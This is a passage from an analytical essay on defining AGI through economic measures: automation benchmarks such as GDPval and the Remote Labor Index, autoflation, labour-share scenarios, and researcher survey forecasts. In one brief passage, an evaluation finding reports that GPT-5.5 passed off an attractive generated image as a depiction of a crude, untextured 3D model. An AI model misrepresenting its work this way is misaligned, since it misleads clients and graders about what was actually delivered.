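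Measuring the percentage is also hard, as Davidson acknowledges. In principle, he says, someone could list the tasks each person does each year and what they earn for them, then ask whether AI could do those tasks instead. Taken literally, this would measure the current basket. In practice, he made a rough estimate from AI companies' revenue, which estimates put at between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. Since 1% of the world's wages came to about $500 billion, he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. That was probably a fair guess in 2023, but the method becomes unreliable as AI gets cheaper. A company that did $500 billion worth of 2020 work for a hundredth of the old price would have revenue of only $5 billion.

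### Two lists that already exist

Nobody has tested AI against all the paid work of 2020, but researchers have built smaller fixed lists as benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. Two of these benchmarks consist of real paid work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses official statistics to choose its occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in 2024. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. People in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Workers with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks drawn from their own work, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. An average task takes an expert seven hours.

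Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's product with the human's without knowing which is which. In 2025 they judged 47.6% of the work by the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the expert's. Much stronger models have appeared since. The comparison used 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, which gave every occupation equal weight regardless of its wage bill, so the figure is not a percentage of the base-year basket.

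*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the market for freelance work. It contains 240 projects, most of them samples of past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. They took people 28.9 hours on average and cost between a few dollars and more than $10,000, with a median of $200. The researchers kept each client's brief, the files that came with it, the freelancer's finished work and the price.

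Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept each AI product as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which the majority says yes. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best system, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what freelancers had charged for the projects each system completed. Manus's total was $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This is about half its automation rate because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

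The best 2025 results on the two benchmarks were 47.6% and 2.5%, though both lists consist of digital work that people do for pay. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the gap to GDPval's emphasis on activities that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, whereas the projects in their own benchmark run from a client's brief to a finished product. Fixing the date of a list keeps the threshold from moving, but the choice of what goes on the list can matter far more than a few years of change in the work.

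### Autoflation

The automation rate ignores what the AI costs to run. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", which is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole fixed bundle of projects:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the freelancers' costs)

The cheapest acceptable cost is the lower of the freelancer's price and the cost of the cheapest AI that completes the project. If no AI completes it, the cheapest acceptable cost is the freelancer's price.

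Suppose freelancers charged $100, $300 and $600 for three projects. An AI completes the first for $10 and the second for $400, but fails at the third. The cheapest way to complete all three costs $10 + $300 + $600 = $910 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 9%. The automation rate is 67%, because the AI completed two of the three projects.

Autoflation works like a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods and services. In the case that worried robo, it moves in the opposite direction from AI's share of the economy. If an AI's running costs fall from $10 to $1 on a project that once cost $100, autoflation rises because the bundle has become even cheaper, while AI's share of spending may well fall. One flaw is that the freelancers' prices date from when they did the work, mostly within the previous five years, and aren't adjusted for inflation. Mazeika and colleagues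 note that these prices probably understate what the work is worth now, which would make AI's savings look smaller than they are.

### The scores in 2026

The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that run the index, published results for three newer models in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, put the top score at 16.1% in July. By either figure, the highest automation rate had grown about sixfold in nine months, and AI still failed at more than four fifths of the projects.

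The list stayed the same during those months, but the test conditions changed. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours for each project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts until one passed or the budget ran out. Some of the improvement presumably came from this help. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If a model spent the full $150 to successfully complete a job that a freelancer had done for $100, the automation rate would rise but autoflation would not change.

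These results also test the claim that two people can check a fixed list. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but the systems they judged failed at nearly everything, and failures such as corrupted files are easy to agree on. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex. GDPval's experts, who judged closer comparisons, agreed 71% of the time.

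Checking is also expensive because it still takes people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores for older AI models matched the human ones. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.25% that people gave it. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture supposedly showed the project's 3D model, but a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude and untextured.

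At least for freelance work, a broad list seems to have no substitute. It would be much easier to use one number, such as the length of project that AI can complete, but the Center for AI Safety tried this and found that success did not become rarer as projects got longer. AI took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, yet it could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

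### What the lists leave out

Both benchmarks omit work that is hard to score. GDPval leaves out physical work, as well as tasks that depend on extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. Its requests also include all the context the worker needs, whereas in a real office, finding out what the boss wants can be a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the AI did worse.

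The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes tutoring because it requires a conversation with the client, project management because it requires a team, and improving a website's search ranking because evaluators would have to wait to see whether the work had succeeded.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on the benchmarks to track real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole professions. A score on either benchmark may therefore overstate how much human work AI can do. The Remote Labor Index also excludes back-end programming, because its web-based evaluation platform could not easily handle it. Since programming is one of the things AI does best, this exclusion may lower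 AI's score.

A defender of a fixed list can fairly say that these are faults of two particular instruments. A better-funded study could test tutoring by having AI teach real pupils for a term, and tutoring would be just as hard to score under a measure based on the economy at the time of testing.

The lists also go out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. About a year after the Remote Labor Index appeared, the marketplace that supplied most of its projects is therefore moving away from them. Patwardhan and colleagues plan to expand GDPval, and suggest that they could eventually compare new models with strong AI instead of with human experts. These changes might improve the benchmark, but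 it would no longer be the same fixed list.

A base-year list remains an accurate record as it ages, just as a census does. But by 2055 there may be few people left who can do the work of 2025, and so few to compare a machine with. The benchmarks have an advantage over a bare list of tasks because they keep the human products. A judge in 2055 could still compare a new machine's floor plan with the one an architect drew in the 2020s, though the judge would have to guess what a client of that time would have accepted.

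### Five decades without a general system

ParrotRobot raised the most serious problem for a base-year definition. Suppose that each decade, new technologies, none of them general, take over 30% of what remains of the 2020 list, measured by 2020 pay. These might be better accounting software in one decade and machines that read medical scans in the next. After n decades, the share left is 0.7 to the power n.

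| Decade | Taken over in that decade | Taken over in total | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 83.2% | 16.8% |

After five decades, machines can do 83% of the original work, though nobody has built anything that resembles a general intelligence. If the threshold is "most" of the work, machines pass it after two decades.

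The 30% is invented, but something like this has already happened over a longer period. The appendix to *Takeoff speeds report* includes the objection that people have automated more than 70% of the tasks of 1700 without explosive economic growth. Davidson does not dispute the figure. If it is roughly right, looms, tractors and calculators would long ago have met a definition of AGI written in 1700 that required machines to do most of the work of the day.

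He replies that speed matters. In the growth models he uses, automating 90% of tasks makes output per person rise more than tenfold, because everyone can concentrate on the remaining tenth. That might mean an unremarkable 1% growth a year if it took 300 years, but it would mean more than 20% a year if it took ten. A drafter could therefore add a time limit, so that AGI has arrived only if machines go from doing 20% of the list to nearly all of it within, say, ten years. The technology in the table would fail this test, since it needs more than four decades to get from 20% to 83%. But the verdict would then depend on history as well as on the machine, because the same system would count as AGI if it appeared suddenly but not if a series of slightly weaker ones had led up to it.

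Another reply is to require that a single system do the work. No decade's technology in the table covers more than 30% of the list, so none does most of the work by itself. This is probably the best defence. The Charter's wording can be read this way, but Davidson's cannot, because he allows AGI to be a collection of many narrow AIs. The defence also needs a rule about what counts as one system, because by 2070 a company could put all five decades of software behind one screen and sell it as a single assistant.

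A drafter could also raise the threshold. If narrow technology automated 30% of the remaining work each decade, it would take about 65 years to reach 90% of the list and about 129 years to reach 99%, and it would never quite finish. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably be general enough to do new jobs as well. But if a definition requires every task, a single obsolete one that nobody has bothered to automate would disqualify a system.

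Or the defender can accept that the definition will only work for a limited time. If narrow technology really did advance at 30% a decade, it would reach a threshold of "most" in a little under twenty years, so a list dated 2020 would need replacing before 2040.

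## Measure against the economy of the day

A drafter could also update the list as the economy changes. ParrotRobot proposed that AGI has arrived when AI could do more than half of economically valuable work even after the economy has adjusted to it. In such an economy, income from AI would make up more than half of GDP, and people's earnings from work would make up far less than half. This test uses the current basket of work, so it values work at today's prices and includes occupations unknown a generation ago.

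The proposal handles both cases that cause problems for a base-year list. Farm machinery does not pass, because its share of the economy is now tiny. Ordinary software that took over 30% of the remaining 2020 work each decade might not pass either, because Baumol's effect could shrink software's share of the economy as fast as it took on new tasks. For its share to exceed one half, a technology has to keep taking over work faster than that work gets cheap and faster than people find new things to do. A collection of narrow tools would probably run out of suitable tasks first. Passing the test is therefore better evidence of generality than taking over all the work on an old list.

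ParrotRobot added that a simple model of the kind associated with the economists Acemoglu and Autor treats the economy as a continuous range of tasks, and that AI would pass by doing more than half of them. If new tasks kept arriving, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines could improve for decades without passing.

The proposal is also practical because statisticians already estimate the labour share, which is conventionally put at 60% in the United States. Nobody has to write thousands of tasks or pay experts to grade the results. Most people live on what they earn from work, so a fall from 60% to 20% would matter a great deal whether or not the machines were called AGI.

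### Three shares that are easy to confuse

AI's share of all spending is the part of the economy's total that goes to work AI does. In the example with tasks A to D, it was 12%.

A second measure is the share of people's remaining paid work that AI could do. ParrotRobot used it in reply to robo, who had imagined AI that does any remote job for almost nothing while human manual labor remains valuable. ParrotRobot argued that people in that world would not say they had AGI, because AI clearly could not do most of what humans were doing at the time.

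Under this measure, every task that employers hand over to AI drops off the list. Imagine an AI that can do everything except cut hair, in an economy where every employer uses it. Everyone who still worked would be a hairdresser, and the AI could do none of the work that people did for pay. The same AI would score higher if employers were slower to adopt it. The measure tracks how far adoption lags behind what AI can do, which is useful to know but is a poor test of whether a machine is general.

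In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, all income goes to either people or machines, so the labour share falls below half exactly when the machines' share rises above half. In a real economy, about 40% of income already goes to the owners of buildings, vehicles and older machines. The labour share could therefore drop from 60% to 49% while AI's share was only 11%.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

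*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, calculates what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy in 2030. It describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change, without assigning probabilities to them. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

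For the first of those figures, Korinek and colleagues use 2024 as the base year and weight tasks by what people earned for them then. They assume that by 2030 AI can affect half of all paid work, including physical work, and that firms use it for 60% of that half. AI then performs 30% of the economy's work. It does nine-tenths of that alone instead of helping someone, so it has taken over 27% outright.

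With their values for the US economy, the labour share comes to

1 − [0.40 + 0.60 × A × (√p − n)] × √r

where 0.40 and 0.60 are the shares of capital and labour in 2024. A is the fraction of 2024's paid work that AI does alone. The cost of that work, relative to what people would have charged for it, is p. New work enters through n, the amount people gain for each unit they lose to AI, and r is the cost of capital relative to an economy without AI. The square roots come from an assumption about buyers. When one kind of work gets cheaper they buy more of it, but not enough to keep their spending on it from falling.

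In the extreme scenario, A is 0.27 and n is 0, because no new work appears. The labour share gets from 60% to 45% in three steps:

1. The whole wage bill for the automated work moves to capital, however small the saving. That is 27% of 60, or about 16 percentage points, which leaves labour with 44%.
2. AI does the work for 45% of the old cost. Spending on it falls from 16% of the economy to 11%, and labour's share recovers to 49%.
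3. Firms compete for computers and other capital, and the cost of capital rises by about 16%. Owners of old and new machines both collect more, and labour ends up with 45%.

New work could change this result. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1987 and 2017 the United States gained about half as much new work as it lost to automation. If that ratio continued (n = 0.5), labour would have 57% after the second step instead of 49%.

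The same scenario gives very different answers to the question of how much work AI does:

| Measure, extreme scenario in 2030 | Result |
|---|---|
| Today's cognitive work that AI performs, alone or with a person | 48% |
| All 2024 work that AI does alone | 27% |
| Work people still do that AI could do alone | 25% |
| Spending on work that AI does alone | 12% |
| Labour share | 45% |

The 12% is AI's part of the income that goes to capital, and it follows from the formula. The 25% requires one more assumption, that AI could also work alone on nine tenths of the tasks that firms have not yet given it. It could then do 45% of the 2024 work by itself, but it does only 27%. The 18% difference is about a quarter of the 73% that people still do. If firms gave AI that work too, the 25% would drop to zero without any change in the AI.

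The two halves of ParrotRobot's proposal also give different results here. Labour's share of GDP has fallen slightly below half, but AI earns only an eighth. Total pay is still almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because GDP is 32% higher. The gains go to owners of capital, and within the workforce, cognitive workers lose about as much as everyone else gains.

### Cheap AI and expensive hands

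In the extreme scenario, wages outside the cognitive occupations end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI. Electricians and care workers become relatively scarce, much as robo expected. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics, but putting other numbers into the same formula shows where robo's case leads.

Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers. If AI did all of their work on its own, no new work appeared and the cost of capital didn't change, the result would depend on how much the AI costs.

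| Cost of AI's work relative to people's | AI's share of income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 37% | 23% |
| Half | 26% | 34% |
| A tenth | 12% | 48% |
| A hundredth | 4% | 56% |

In the last row, AI does every office job in the country at a hundredth of the old cost, yet the labour share is only four points below where it started. That is higher than in the extreme scenario, where AI does less than half as much. Anyone watching the labour share would see it fall while AI spread, then rise again as AI became cheaper, and could easily conclude that the technology had failed.

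These figures depend heavily on how buyers respond to prices. Economists measure that response with the elasticity of substitution, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5. If it were 1, spending on each kind of work would stay constant however cheap the work became, and the labour share would be 23% in every row. AI would then get the same credit for old work under the current basket as under the base-year basket. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so nobody can yet tell how far apart the two measures would be.

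ParrotRobot could accept the table and say that an AI is not general if it cannot do physical work. That view is reasonable and fits the Charter, which does not exclude physical work. It also sets a very demanding threshold. AI's share never exceeds 37% in the table, so AI that did only cognitive work could not earn half of GDP at any of these prices. It would also have to do physical work or replace much of the older capital.

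Capable robots might make the labour share a better guide, since people would have fewer scarce skills left to sell. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and finds that the labour share tends towards zero.

Customers may still want some work done by a human. One scenario discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell is an economy in which people sell each other services they prefer to get from a person, such as making coffee. They would spend some of their money on machine-made goods, and machines would not spend it on human services in return. The human part of the economy would seemingly keep shrinking, but Imas was reluctant to make a forecast when asked.

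### Owners, prices and laws

The labour share also changes for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as market power. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets, in which prices fall to match costs. A company with a monopoly on AI could instead charge nearly as much as the workers it replaced. If its AI cost a hundredth as much to run as those workers had, the same AI would result in a labour share of 23% under the monopoly (the top row of the table) and 56% under competition (the bottom row).

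The labour share also depends on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how readily investors provide more capital when returns rise. The labour share in 2030 ranged from 41% to 49%, though AI did the same work in every run. If AGI were defined by a labour share threshold of 45%, some of these economies would have it and others would not.

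Ownership can also make the figures unclear. If a self-employed bookkeeper uses AI to do the books and keeps the fees, statisticians have to decide how much of her income is pay for work and how much is a return on the software. Governments also affect the result. A law requiring a licensed accountant to sign every set of accounts would keep money flowing to accountants even if they did nothing but sign. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the scenarios, said that they are "not predetermined" and that people have some control over which future they get.

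The labour share changes even without AI. In the substantial scenario it falls by four percentage points in four years, which Korinek and colleagues note is only slightly less than its whole decline in the four decades after 1980. A country that depends on oil could pay its workers less than half of national income without any AI.

A defender can deal with the oil country by insisting on the other part of ParrotRobot's proposal, that AI itself must earn more than half. Leaving out older capital and comparing AI's earnings only with people's would improve the definition further, since it is about work. AI would then have 21% of the combined total in the extreme scenario. It would have 62% in the top row of the table and 6% in the bottom row, so the monopoly problem remains. Statisticians would also have to separate what AI earns from the profits of the firms that use it. Because laws and markets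 differ between countries, the same system might count as AGI in one country but not in its neighbour, unless the definition used worldwide figures.

### Waiting for the economy to adjust

Income statistics reflect only the AI that firms have adopted. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, people were using AI for tasks that made up about 14% of American work, but only about one in ten times they did those tasks. AI therefore performed around 1.4% of the work. In July, Fortune (2026) reported McCrory's conclusion that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often give to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

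Korinek and colleagues think these figures are compatible both with a technology of modest importance and with the first years of a dramatic change. If an AI able to do most of the economy's work arrived, the labour share would not change immediately. This delay hardly matters to a historian, but a government that wanted warning would learn that AGI existed only after income had moved from workers to owners.

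ParrotRobot's wording suggests a solution, because it refers to what AI *would* be able to do after the economy had adjusted. Someone could take today's AI, assume that every firm adopts it, and calculate the resulting shares. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, already lets anyone enter their own assumptions and see the resulting economy. But the verdict would then depend on those assumptions. Two economists who agreed about what an AI could do might disagree about whether it was AGI because one assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the other assumed 1.

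The calculation also needs a figure for how much of today's work the AI could do. Getting that figure takes the same testing as a base-year list, so the practical advantage of using published statistics disappears.

### Competence and coordination

Another approach defines AGI by capabilities but draws the lines where the economy would start to behave differently. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay from Google's DeepMind Institute, does this with a model of firms. In a note on Substack, Imas argued that a single AI working alone is the wrong thing to study, because competition between organisations is what changes an economy.

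Imas and his co-authors measure two capabilities. Competence is how well an AI does a particular task, such as coding, by itself. Coordination is how well AIs work together. When coordination is below 1, adding members to a team raises output per member at first and then lowers it, so a firm has a best size. Above 1, every extra member raises output per member, so a firm can keep gaining by growing. They call the limit on firm size the "Coasian ceiling", after Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why a whole economy doesn't merge into one company.

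Their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), defines four levels of AI:

- Minimal AGI at least matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination. It does not beat the best human at every task, and its coordination is below 1.
- Supercompetent AI beats every human at every task, but its coordination is no higher than 1.
- Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1, but does not beat the best human at every task.
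- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) beats every human at every task and in coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

The paper gives the example of an economy of 14 people. The figures here come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). Six programmers score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the opposite scores. Two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at getting others to work together. Without AI, programmers and writers team up and earn 4.15 each, while coordinators earn 2.41.

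When minimal AGI arrives, all 14 people keep working, but total pay drops by almost a third. Specialists' pay falls by 30% to 2.90, and coordinators' pay falls by 46% to 1.30. Specialists used to earn a lot because their skills were scarce, but now anyone with computing power can make more copies of an AI that has some of those skills. If AI becomes supercompetent, specialists earn only 0.39, less than the coordinators' 0.48, because firms full of brilliant but badly coordinated AIs still need someone to organise them.

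Imas and colleagues therefore expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment. Average wages could still be a poor signal, since in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues they rise by 10% while wages for cognitive work fall. The economy of 14 people has no electricians or care workers whose wages could rise while those for cognitive work fall.

The model also suggests that the economy can change without much warning. If AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its competence improves, firms replace human specialists gradually. If competence stays at 4 and coordination improves instead, all 12 specialists keep their places until firms made up entirely of AIs take over the market, and then lose them all at once. A measure based on who was doing the work would not have changed before that point. Real AI teams still seem to be some way from the threshold. 新智元 puts their equivalent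 score between 0.48 and 0.68, and *Organizing Intelligence* cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between AIs.

These definitions have a clear advantage over the labour share because researchers could test an AI's competence and coordination before any firm had adopted it, and the result would not depend on laws or monopolies. However, testing competence again requires a list of tasks. The model has only two, coding and writing, so beating every human at "every task" means beating them at both. A real test would need many more tasks, and someone would have to choose them and decide when to replace them.

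The coordination threshold depends less on what work exists at the time. It is based on whether larger teams of AIs get more done per member, which would mean the same in 2060 as it does now, even if all of the work had changed. But meeting it would be little evidence of generality, because thousands of AIs could cooperate perfectly on a single kind of work and be useless at everything else.

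## Cover all the work a human could do, now or later

A drafter who does not want to maintain a list can require AGI to do all human work, whatever that turns out to be. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which METR quotes, comes close. It covers "essentially any phase" of military or industrial operations "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed" and names no occupations and no year, so it applies to whatever needs a human mind when somebody reads it. The Census Bureau did not add "cybersecurity analyst" to its index of job titles until 2018, but Gubrud's wording covered the job from the start.

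Requiring an AI to do all the work also makes the choice of weights irrelevant. If the AI in the four-task example could do A, B, C and D, it would score 100% on both the base-year and current baskets, whether tasks were weighted by pay, by hours or equally. At any lower threshold, the choice of weights can change whether an AI passes. Baumol's effect can't change a score of 100%, because the AI can do the expensive tasks as well as the ones that have become cheap.

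### Every task or every occupation

The best-known definitions of this kind come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these surveys. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

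A second question was about "full automation of labour" (FAOL), which is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines can do it without help, "better and more cheaply than human workers". This question had the same instructions about jury service and feasibility as the first.

Grace and colleagues ran the survey in October 2023. They invited more than 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The HLMI question went to 1,714 respondents and the FAOL question to 774. Half the respondents estimated the probability of each milestone within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

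The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. These dates are not the middle respondent's answers, although people often call them medians. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls.

The gap had already appeared in the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

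| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. A nurse's job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do the nurse's job and every other job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL respondents, before giving a date, had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

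That exercise may have made the respondents more cautious without making them more accurate. The 2024 preprint of the same title, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, sorts their answers into O\*NET's job families. "Computer and Mathematical" drew the most answers, 91, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. So AI researchers tended to put their own kind of work last. Three years later, programming is one of the occupations that AI has changed most.

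Some respondents may also have ignored the instructions. The preprint suggests that people might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or might take FAOL to require adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake in their RAND report, where they write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording rules out that requirement. A commenter on *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post about the gap, also assumed that FAOL meant adoption, but still expected it to come only slightly later than HLMI.

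Part of the gap could reflect a real difference between automating tasks and automating occupations. Somebody has to decide which patient the nurse sees first and notice when one task has made another pointless. If respondents did not count this as a task, they had reason to expect occupations to take longer. The 2025 benchmark results fit this explanation, since AI did far better on GDPval's self-contained tasks than on whole freelance projects. But it is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 69 years to learn to combine them. The forecasts for a 10% chance were also only ten years apart, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

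The forecast dates are not very reliable. Respondents who estimated the probability of HLMI by given years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities put it 17 years away. Narrower milestones have often arrived earlier than forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

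The gap is still useful evidence that wording affects the answers. People with the same expertise read two definitions that both meant "all work", and their answers differed by most of a lifetime. Anyone who defines AGI this way should at least say whether "work" means tasks or occupations, and whether combining the tasks is itself a task.

### Other surveys, other wordings

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) made two small changes to the definition, requiring machines to be able to do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". "Currently" makes the definition a base-year list, which excludes work that people took up after 2019, and "almost" allows machines to fail at some tasks. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would meet this definition by 2060, practically the same forecast as for HLMI in the 2016 and 2022 surveys,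 so neither change seems to have affected forecasts much.

The main survey has had at least one more round. In AlexChalk's (2025) forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

Other forecasters have moved away from "every task". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that exceeds the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

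The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, gave a date of 2047. These dates are not comparable with the 2023 survey's, because they come from different people and assume AGI arrives before 2100.

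Even the term HLMI no longer has a fixed meaning. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. In its previous open survey, the median date respondents gave for HLMI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected it later, so their accuracy that year gives little reason to prefer either group's dates.

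### Work as a set of costs

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* gives the position a mathematical form. The model starts from a set Ω (omega) of all valuable work, in which each type of work is an item ω. The amount of ω that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computing power (compute), and α is the amount of compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 50 units of compute to replicate, then 100 units produce as much bookkeeping as two hours of human work. If nobody knows how to make a computer do something, its α is infinite.

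AGI exists in this model when every α in the set is finite. The model includes physical work by assuming that computers can control whatever machinery it requires. The set Ω isn't tied to a date, so in principle it covers future work too. However, Restrepo describes AGI as able to perform "all work currently accomplished by humans", and "currently" again limits the definition to today's work.

People can still have jobs in this world because compute is scarce. Suppose a unit of compute earns $2 when firms use it for something else. An hour of the bookkeeper's work saves 50 units, so it is worth $100 to an employer, even though a computer could do the work. Employers won't pay more than that, and competition between them keeps the wage from falling below it.

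Some occupations may remain entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. In supplementary work, so many people may be willing to work that wages settle below the cost of the compute needed to replace them, so firms have no reason to automate.

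The labour share tends to zero because compute keeps growing and the human workforce does not. Labour's share of income cannot exceed

human compute / (Q + human compute)

where "human compute" is the amount needed to replicate the whole workforce and Q is now all the compute in the economy. If the workforce is equivalent to 100 units and the economy has 100 units of compute, people earn at most half of all income. With 900 units they earn at most 10%, and with 9,900 at most 1%. This doesn't make them poorer. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, since a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

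The model also shows that little might change when AGI arrives. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. If replicating a person's work took as much compute as a brain uses, those computers could replace 1,000 to 100,000 people. Real AI might need much less compute for many tasks, but AGI in this sense could still exist for years while nearly everyone went to work as usual. A definition based on feasibility should allow for that.

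But requiring only that the compute be finite is too weak. A program that examined every possible line of play would play perfect chess with a finite amount of compute, though far more than anyone will ever have. A computer could likewise do any task whose answers it can check, by trying every answer in turn. Restrepo can ignore this because compute can grow without limit in the model. A definition meant for actual systems needs to limit how much compute a task can take.

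HLMI has such a limit, since machines must work "more cheaply" than people, but in Restrepo's economy they might never meet it. Wages adjust until the bookkeeper earns exactly what the compute to do the same work would cost, and workers in occupations that stay human earn less than the compute to replace them would cost. In the long run, machines can do all the work people still do, but none of it more cheaply. A drafter could avoid this by comparing the machine's cost with wages in a stated year, or by allowing machines to cost somewhat more than people, as the Forecasting Research Institute does.

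### Whether human work has a most difficult task

Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do everything on the list. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, examines what happens if the list has no end. METR cites the paper on whether demand for human labour would survive AGI. Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, and machines learn the simple ones first. If the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity, machines can reach it, and wages then collapse. If there is no maximum and enough of the work is very complex, people always have work left, and wages may rise forever.

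In Restrepo's model, too, pay for a skill can drop sharply when machines learn the last task that depended on it, though total wages end up higher than before AGI. The two models' results for pay differ partly because their assumptions about what else is scarce differ. We can define AGI without settling which assumptions are right.

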